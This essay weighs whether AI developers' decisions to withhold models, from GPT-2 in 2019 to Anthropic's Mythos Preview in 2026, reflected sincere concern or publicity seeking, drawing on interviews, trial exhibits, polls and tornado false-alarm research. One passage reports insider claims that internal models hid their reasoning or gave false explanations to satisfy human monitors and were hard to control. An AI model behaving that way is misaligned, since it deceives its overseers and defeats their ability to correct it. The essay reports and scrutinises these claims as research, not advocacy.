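Shevlane spoke to 37 people between 2019 and 2021, usually for about an hour. He met some at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to researchers who had published papers. Most of the people he emailed never replied, and he suspected that the ones who did were unusually interested in AI risk. He gave most interviewees pseudonyms. He was studying how researchers control access to risky work, so he had no obvious stake in whether OpenAI had been sincere. He did join DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, in April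 2022, after drafting the thesis but before finishing his revisions.

### Inside OpenAI before the announcement

The main source is a senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane calls Cameron. According to Cameron, OpenAI made nearly all its release decisions after many staff had played with the system. They did this with GPT-2 during 2018, and asked one another whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Most people, including Cameron, were unsure, but many became worried when they saw samples. Some told him not to release the model before the US midterm elections in November. Another OpenAI interviewee linked the worry to misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

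The worry grew as training continued and the model improved. That December or January, Cameron used GPT-2 in an airport to write fake news about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results on the company's internal chat and noted which attempt had produced each one, so colleagues would not think he had picked the best. He said the samples made people "freak out a lot more".

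This supports the defence, because the staff who wanted to wait until after the midterms were worried months before OpenAI had an announcement to promote, and a delay that nobody outside knows about brings no publicity. But Cameron described these events a year or more later, after critics had called the decision a stunt, and he had a reason to remember the worry best. The chat messages would be stronger evidence than his memory of them.

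Cameron also called the decision partly "a symbolic thing", meant to prepare the field for more capable models. He said OpenAI had expected a hostile reception: "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". If so, OpenAI was not trying to impress other researchers. But a symbolic act needs an audience, and OpenAI could still have wanted to impress everyone else.

The best evidence in the interviews for the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is that it wanted to frame the subject before Google did. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that Google would soon have a similar model and would play down the risks. A laboratory competing for attention would have hurried to speak first, but so would one that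 sincerely wanted to warn the public before a rival presented the same technology as harmless.

The interviews offer less support for the secrecy charge. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of the Grover study, applied to OpenAI's partnership programme and found its terms too restrictive for his research. OpenAI offered his group a demo of one of the smaller versions of GPT-2, without the weights or any way to change how the program chose its words. Vanya Cohen of Brown University and a fellow student, Aaron Gokaslan, also wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access. Both groups built their own models instead. A company protecting a valuable asset might well set such terms, but so might one that feared a leak, and OpenAI released the model publicly that November.

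Cameron said that in April 2019, after the headlines had faded, a member of OpenAI's policy team "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. People who had wanted only press coverage would have had little reason to care by then. The remark also supports EFF's complaint that OpenAI announced a danger before properly assessing it.

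In June, Jack Clark spoke privately with Connor Leahy, the student who was planning to publish his own copy of GPT-2. Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had given in public, citing the Russian disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing, until a researcher at another institute persuaded him that the norm of caution mattered more than GPT-2. Clark made the same case in private as in public, but this is only modest evidence that he believed it, because OpenAI would have wanted Leahy to hold back whatever its motive.

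OpenAI publicly presented its November release of the full weights as the completion of its plan, though Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

The journalist Karen Hao covers these years in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, also co-led the team that developed the model. He knew better than most people what it could do and had more to gain if the public thought it important.

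### A deliberately dull paper

OpenAI was much quieter about GPT-3. Cameron said that the model had existed for a long time before the company published its paper in May 2020, and that OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months. He attributed the delay to concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Some people who worry about AGI fear that publishing impressive results encourages others to build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. For the same reason, OpenAI made the paper "dull", in Cameron's word, by filling it with graphs and analysis. The paper gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing, the easiest way to show readers what GPT-3 could do.

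A laboratory seeking publicity would not have delayed publishing its work on GPT-3. OpenAI risked another group publishing first, and Cameron remembered the wait as nerve-racking. But the delay fits the accusation of secrecy fairly well. OpenAI was working on its API during those months, so waiting also kept rivals from learning about GPT-3 while the company prepared to sell it.

Shevlane found that Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, almost two months after the paper came out, when early users of the API were posting demonstrations online. He pointed out that OpenAI's researchers wanted little attention for GPT-3, but that the product would not have sold if nobody had heard of it.

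### Restraint with little publicity

Other companies held back models in 2019 and 2020 without drawing much attention to it. The table gives Shevlane's main examples. In some cases the company gave a reason, and in others the only explanation comes from someone outside the company.

| Company and date | Model | What it held back | Reason, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, July 2019 | Pluribus, a poker program better than any human | The program | Cheating in online poker (press report) |
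| NVIDIA, August 2019 | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | Weights | Fear of bad publicity (Cameron) |
| Microsoft, November 2019 | A chatbot trained on Reddit conversations | A small piece of code needed to produce replies | Possible offensive replies (Microsoft) |
| Google, January 2020 | A chatbot, 2.6 billion parameters | Weights and a public demo | Safety and bias (Google) |
| Microsoft, February 2020 | Turing-NLG, 17 billion parameters | Weights | Risks of machine-written text (Cameron) |

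Facebook researchers working with Harvard trained a model almost as large as GPT-2 to study how to detect machine-written text, and did not publish the model.

These companies published papers or blog posts about most of the systems, so they hid the decision to withhold them more than the systems themselves. Turing-NLG had eleven times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Microsoft could easily have attracted similar headlines by calling it dangerous. It did not, so the accusation of seeking publicity hardly applies. Withholding was not always effective, however. Other programmers had written replacements for the code missing from Microsoft's chatbot, and one of the chatbot's creators linked to their work.

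If Cameron was right about NVIDIA, a company can also quietly withhold a model to protect its reputation, even if it does not much fear the model. NVIDIA published the code for training Megatron, and Gokaslan said that a high school student with enough money could have used it to build such a model. Publishing the code is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of misuse or a wish to keep the method from competitors. Robin, a member of OpenAI's policy team, suggested a simpler explanation: NVIDIA sells the chips that train large models, so it gains from making training easy and has less reason to give away a finished model.

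Cameron said that OpenAI had made "a loud enough noise" about misuse, for long enough, to change the incentives of anyone releasing a model. By his account, the headlines were useful for safety because they made other companies afraid of similar ones. He is not an ideal witness, because he did not work at NVIDIA and his explanation is favorable to OpenAI, crediting it with changing how other companies behaved. Shevlane could not interview the people behind the Google, Microsoft and Facebook projects, so their side is missing.

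Google's treatment of Gokaslan and Cohen supports the idea that companies were thinking about the press, even when helping someone else release a model. Its cloud service gave the two students free computing power to rebuild GPT-2. According to Gokaslan, the team in charge was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because it didn't want stories about Google giving out dangerous computing power.

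Some developers held back models even though they were not very worried. AI21, an Israeli company, wrote that people overemphasised the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's release schedule for its own GPT-2-like model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, also followed OpenAI's schedule. One of its staff told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to release a large model first after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that the company had expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway.

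Large companies can also keep quiet about risks. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru not to publish a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress the discussion. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Shevlane that AI researchers have two conversations about risk, one quietly among themselves and another in public. Shevlane found that most of them played down the pace of progress in public. People who call withholding models a publicity tactic assume the opposite, that developers sound more alarmed in public than they are in private.

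### Records from *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in late April 2026 and put many of the founders' private messages on the public record. In one respect they are better evidence than interviews, because the founders wrote them as events happened. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exhibits.

OpenAI's founders planned to control dangerous releases before the organisation existed. In October 2015 Sam Altman proposed to Musk that they start a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. OpenAI had no product or investors to protect at the time, so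 it did not invent the idea later as an excuse for secrecy. Still, Altman was asking Musk for money in the October email, and Musk was known to fear AI, so a promise of strict controls was likely to please him.

Other exhibits support the secrecy charge. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, its open research might make things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, and told them that Karpathy was right. Three months later OpenAI said in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. By then, at least two of its leaders had received a commercial argument for publishing less. The email doesn't show that the argument persuaded them,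 and two years earlier Sutskever had given a safety reason for sharing less.

In October 2020 Altman defended the exclusive GPT-3 licence in text messages to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without "many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the best way to get them, and he stressed that OpenAI could still offer the model to everyone through its API. Misuse does not come up in the messages quoted by The Verge. Musk answered that OpenAI should not be, or appear to be, hypocritical. He later sent Altman a link to a social media post that called the exclusive licence one of Musk's worst management blunders. Altman replied that OpenAI had finally hired a full-time public relations person. His reply suggests that OpenAI's publicity operation in 2019 was less professional than some critics imagined, though Clark had once managed its communications.

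The trial also produced testimony about whether OpenAI followed its own release rules. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think this model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set good precedents before it built more powerful ones. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the competitor Musk had founded.

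Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, so the collection is not a fair sample of what OpenAI's leaders wrote. The email about the bylaws, for example, also appears in a selection OpenAI published to argue that Musk himself had wanted a profit-making company. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge warned lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so neither side had much reason to look for documents about why OpenAI had withheld a particular model.

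In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer accused OpenAI's leaders of failing both to open-source their technology and to put safety first, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported. These demands can conflict when a model is dangerous, because publishing its weights would be unsafe. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI kept its models closed.

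### A resignation and two dozen sources

By autumn 2026, insiders were accusing their employers of too little caution more often than of raising false alarms. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

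Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure they faced, not fake. Coxon said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

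Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believed in the danger, because someone who thought the risk imaginary would have little reason to give up a career over it. Hubinger's reply is weaker evidence because he kept his job, and Bender and Hanna would say his 10% figure makes AI companies look powerful. But a marketing department would be unlikely to suggest admitting that the company has no plan.

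Both men were discussing future systems more intelligent than people, not explaining a decision to withhold a model. Someone can fear such systems and still think that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Coxon's complaint also implies that sincere fear among the staff had not been enough to make either company act responsibly.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training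 new models.

Mills does not name the sources, and some were outsiders, so readers cannot tell how many work at either company, what they have seen for themselves, or how typical their views are. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Parts of the story would make good advertising, since a model too powerful ever to release sounds like a remarkable product, but the sources' complaints about their bosses would not. Several employees said that executives were out of touch with the risks, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

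Many employees at AI companies own shares in them, but it is hard to say which way this would bias what they tell reporters. Talk of an extraordinary unreleased model might raise a company's value, or lower it if the company can never sell the model. Some insiders do speak against their financial interest. Todor Markov, one of twelve former OpenAI employees who asked the court to let them submit arguments in Musk's lawsuit, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

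Even if every source was sincere, employees' fears do not explain what a company decides. Mills describes one proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields. Frightened researchers might support this because fewer people could misuse the models, but an executive might support it because competitors could not study or copy them and the company could still use them for its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so cost it money. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

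## How the suspicion affected later decisions and reactions

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 could protect people only until someone else published an equivalent model. By June 2019 two outside groups had built models of the same size, and by September two more had done so. Some of the people involved distrusted OpenAI, while others only disagreed with it.

### Copies of GPT-2

The clearest case of distrust leading someone to copy GPT-2 is that of Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He had once admired OpenAI but suspected it of withholding the model out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him. He said OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and that he found it "much cooler to do something scary".

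Leahy spent roughly 200 hours on the project during a university vacation, and estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him 80% of what he needed. His main obstacle was computing power. He had basically given up when the staff of a Google programme that lends processors to researchers asked him for feedback, heard what he was trying to build and gave him a much larger machine. He valued the computing at about $43,000, close to the $50,000 Howard had worked out in February.

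In June, Leahy announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. The next day he had a call with Jack Clark and some of GPT-2's creators, which worried him but did not persuade him.

Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, persuaded Leahy to change his mind and withhold his copy of the model. Shlegeris conceded that releasing it would do little direct harm, but argued that researchers needed to get used to giving each other time when someone was unsure about a model, because later models would be far more dangerous. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm.

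Leahy's copy performed much worse than GPT-2. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Lower scores are better. On a test made from Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's model scored 43.79. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. Leahy came to doubt that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had announced a frightening model before measuring it properly, as critics accused OpenAI of doing, though in his case the cause was haste.

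Three other groups built comparable models that year:

| When (2019) | Who built the model | Parameters | What they did with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | 1.5 billion | Sent them to researchers on request, published them in September |
| June | Leahy | 1.5 billion | Withheld them |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | 1.5 billion | Published them |
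| September | Salesforce (CTRL) | 1.6 billion | Published them |

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because defenders would be unable to study them. He held back the largest version at first to avoid annoying colleagues who disagreed. But when researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and then sent it to them. His team also published the code for training it, so a determined fraudster could probably have obtained the model.

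Gokaslan and Cohen, two graduate students, wrote with colleagues in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to be able to build on their model, and that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate. Their title ended "Because You Can Too". On standard tests, their model was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had just released.

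They trained ten versions with about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, and the first version was the best. Their post originally included the $500,000 figure, but they removed it after a reader asked who had that much to spare. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train one such model for less than $10,000. The two had asked some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but got no reply, and they did not tell OpenAI's policy staff that they were going to publish.

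OpenAI had not published its training data, so Brown University graduate students collected a similar set of web pages, called OpenWebText. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month after the controversy had ended, according to the university's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

One of the standard reassurances about GPT-2 was that criminals could hardly control what it wrote. Salesforce's model, CTRL, removed that reassurance by letting users ask for text in a chosen style, including that of an online forum for conspiracy theories. The researchers consulted the Partnership on AI before publishing, but not OpenAI's policy team. They also asked users not to promote violence or hatred with the model, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

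Varshney, Keskar and Socher, three of the researchers behind CTRL, explained their doubts about OpenAI's approach in *Pretrained AI Models* (2019). They called OpenAI's self-regulation "rather limited" because it had stopped distributing one model without stopping the research. They argued that scientists absorbed in their own work rarely judge its risks well, and that this is especially hard for AI researchers because they compete for the top places on public rankings of test scores. They also thought that news of an achievement often spurs rivals more than a description of the method does. These arguments do not depend on OpenAI having been insincere.

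All four groups trained their models on Google's computers. Gokaslan told Shevlane that this served Google's interests, because for a time it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's processors than on NVIDIA's, and papers that used Google's were good advertising. Leahy, who suspected OpenAI of acting for profit, could only build his copy because Google was promoting its hardware.

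Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months before they could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI took almost nine months to publish the full GPT-2 itself, so withholding it protected very little during roughly the last two months.

It is harder to say whether distrust shortened the delay. Clark later suspected that some groups copied GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong, and Gokaslan and Cohen's title supports this. But Leahy, who said he had acted because he suspected greed, never published his model. Those who did publish objected mainly to the policy, and would have objected even if they had been certain that OpenAI was sincere.

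### Developers who waited

Hugging Face and AI21 could have released large models too, but they followed OpenAI's schedule. AI21 did so even though it thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology.

Belief in the danger therefore does not explain who published and who waited. AI21 doubted the danger and still waited, as did Leahy after Shlegeris told him that his model would do little harm. Both were willing to give another developer the benefit of the doubt, which is a small sacrifice when the wait is a few months. A developer with a reputation for presenting business decisions as caution could hardly expect the same, particularly if it did not say when the wait would end.

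The episode also started a discussion among companies. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers disagreed about whether laboratories should check their papers for malicious uses before publication. One guest, who had recently designed a major company's review process, left intending to look into adding such a check. Several large companies quietly held back models over the following year, though only OpenAI's own staff credit GPT-2 with changing how those companies behaved.

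### The quiet launch of GPT-3

OpenAI could have promoted GPT-3 in May 2020 with a more alarming result than any it had for GPT-2. People could tell the model's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. OpenAI reported this in the long technical paper that introduced GPT-3 and published no accompanying blog post.

The ridicule of 2019 may explain the change. Researchers had accused OpenAI of staging a publicity stunt, and the company might well have wanted to avoid a repeat. In July 2020, when early users were posting demonstrations of GPT-3 online, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the hype about it was "way too much", which suggests that he had at least become wary of the word.

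But the senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron gave a different reason for the dull paper: OpenAI feared that impressive results would encourage others to race towards artificial general intelligence. He also said that OpenAI had expected the hostile reception of GPT-2. If so, the criticism taught it little. OpenAI also publicized its later work, announcing its API two weeks after the paper and promoting GPT-4 heavily in 2023. The earlier criticism may therefore have influenced OpenAI, but this is undocumented, and any influence did not last.

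The effect on Clark's own thinking is more certain. Willison (2024) quotes Clark's retrospective on GPT-2, in which Clark warns that governments seldom give up powers, so people should be "extremely cautious" about assigning them. Clark had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models. He still recommended that governments monitor AI, but he became less willing to base stronger rules on predictions because he had been wrong about how soon the harms would come.

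### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, many people remembered GPT-2. Gary Marcus cited it as a precedent when he accused Anthropic of having played the media. The argument is that some of the same people said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, it came out nine months later, and nothing terrible happened, so nobody should take them seriously now.

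This misstates what OpenAI said. The company had admitted that its decision might be wrong, and the confident predictions of disaster came mainly from headlines. A quiet year after the release refutes those predictions without refuting what OpenAI said.

"Nothing happened" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can check what would have followed an immediate release.

GPT-2's text could do harm only by deceiving or overwhelming readers, while Mythos Preview's exploits don't depend on anyone believing them. The UK's AI Security Institute could therefore test Mythos Preview directly, and it confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's ability to exploit flaws.

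The false alarm over GPT-2 should count for much less once such tests exist, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone would have given even odds that Anthropic's warning was right, but lowers them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, because of GPT-2. Suppose also that the institute's results are 20 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. The results raise the odds to 20 to 3, or 87%. Without GPT-2, they would have raised them to 20 to 1, or 95%. The false alarm therefore lowers the estimate by 25 percentage points before the tests and by 8 afterwards.

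But tests can't settle Anthropic's prediction that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe, because that depends on what people will do. Clark admits that he and his colleagues got this kind of judgement wrong in 2019, when they foresaw the harms correctly but expected them too soon. That precedent is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's sense of timing and scale, but it gives little reason to doubt that Mythos Preview could break into computers.

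### Who acted on the warning

Governments and banks acted while the argument was still going on. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the risk such models posed to their systems, Bloomberg reported. JPMorganChase had already joined Project Glasswing as a launch partner. By the end of April, the White House was resisting Anthropic's plan to give the model to more companies, partly for security reasons.

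The Commerce Department took the strongest action with its export-control order of 12 June, which covered even Fable 5, with its added safeguards. Officials who thought the claimed danger was marketing would have had little reason to issue the order, unless they wanted leverage over the company for some other purpose. Anthropic's own warnings plausibly led to the order, but this is an inference.

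Those who dismissed the warning included Marcus, Bruce Schneier and Altman. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and said the industry's gloom had not helped it with the public. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September he and Elon Musk nevertheless endorsed an essay in which Dario Amodei called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman may not have changed his mind about Mythos Preview, since he could think that warning was overblown and still fear future AI.

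Officials and bankers did not have to trust Anthropic in order to act. Weather economists describe such choices with a simple rule. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the probability of the harmful event is p, then it pays to protect when

p > C / L

A bank that can avoid a $100 million theft by spending $1 million on urgent software repairs should do so if the chance of the theft is more than 1%. If suspicion of Anthropic's motives lowers the bank's estimate of that chance from 50% to 10%, the bank should still make the repairs. A newspaper columnist has far less to lose by being wrong, and so can be more sceptical.

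Under the same rule, suspicion does affect decisions when C is close to L. Halting the development of stronger models may be such a case, because it might deprive a country of a large part of what it hopes to gain from AI. People will therefore want to be nearly certain of the danger before they agree to a halt, and doubts about the companies' honesty are more likely to weaken support for a halt than support for repairing software.

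### Reactions to the November delay

Much of the criticism had changed by the time Anthropic delayed its next training run on 30 November 2026. Critics in 2019 had questioned whether the danger existed. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project accepted that it did, but calculated that the delay would hardly postpone it. The online commenter who wondered whether Anthropic gave up anything by delaying was raising a new form of the old suspicion, that the company took credit for a sacrifice it had not made. Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic partial credit, and investors were evidently not alarmed.

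These reactions came mostly from people who follow AI closely, many of whom had worried about it for years, so they do not represent general opinion. They do suggest that when an audience believes the models could kill people, it objects to a six-week delay as a token gesture and not, as those who think the models are harmless do, as a stunt.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

In 2019, several critics of OpenAI feared that a false alarm would lead people to ignore the next alarm. Weather researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They have studied it most thoroughly for tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

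In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare places by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio (a typical difference between places) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

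Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualty counts, without observing how people behaved, that residents of places with many false alarms had stopped taking shelter. This is reasonable, but such places may also differ in ways that the records do not show.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) observed decisions directly in a laboratory experiment for *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. In each round, participants decided whether to have a town's roads salted that night. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the roads froze. Participants had a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and the researchers varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. Participants followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. When told the probability of freezing, they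 followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

Later surveys disagree about whether the effect exists outside the laboratory. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Joseph Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But residents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual ratios, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have influenced them.

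In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they would. Unlike casualty records, though, the surveys relied on what people said they would do in a tornado, which may differ from what they actually do.

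These studies show that false alarms likely have a moderate effect in some circumstances, but that a single one does not destroy trust. Most Americans in tornado country have lived through several false alarms, and many still take shelter when warned.

Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to AI warnings. The public agency that issues a tornado warning earns nothing from it, while an AI company may profit from its own. People also learn within an hour whether a tornado came, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that AI companies often warn about models that neither the public nor the government has seen. If a company then withholds the model and no disaster follows, people can't tell whether the warning was false or the precaution worked. There have also been too few prominent AI warnings since 2019 for anyone to calculate a false alarm ratio, or for most people to learn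 one from experience.

LeClerc and Joslyn's result about probabilities may apply better to AI warnings, because it concerns how people use advice they don't fully trust. OpenAI admitted its uncertainty about GPT-2 in words, which the headlines left out. Newspapers might have been more likely to report a number. A number would also have given people a way to hold OpenAI accountable, since if a developer often gives a 10% chance of harm, the harm should occur about one time in ten.

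### What the public believes

Belief in the danger of AI has held steady or risen in the United States, even though GPT-2 and later alarms could have made the public more skeptical of warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The false alarms may still have slowed the growth of concern, but any such effect was too weak to reverse the trend.

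The closest polling on the publicity charge is a Politico survey of more than 2,000 American adults in September 2026. Landymore reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning about the end of humanity as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 48% agreed that development should pause. The poll came about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when warnings were getting heavy news coverage, so the share who saw them as a stunt might be higher in a calmer month.

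Many Americans share the concerns behind AI companies' warnings without trusting the leaders who issue them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views.

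Distrust of the companies seems to lead people to support outside control more than to become complacent. In the same poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Such standards can appeal both to people who think a company exaggerates the danger of its models and to people who think it hides the danger, because neither group wants to rely on the company's word.

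None of these pollsters asked about withheld models. Politico asked why AI leaders warn about human extinction, not whether the warnings are exaggerated. A person could think that Amodei sincerely fears superintelligence and that Anthropic oversold Mythos Preview, or the reverse.
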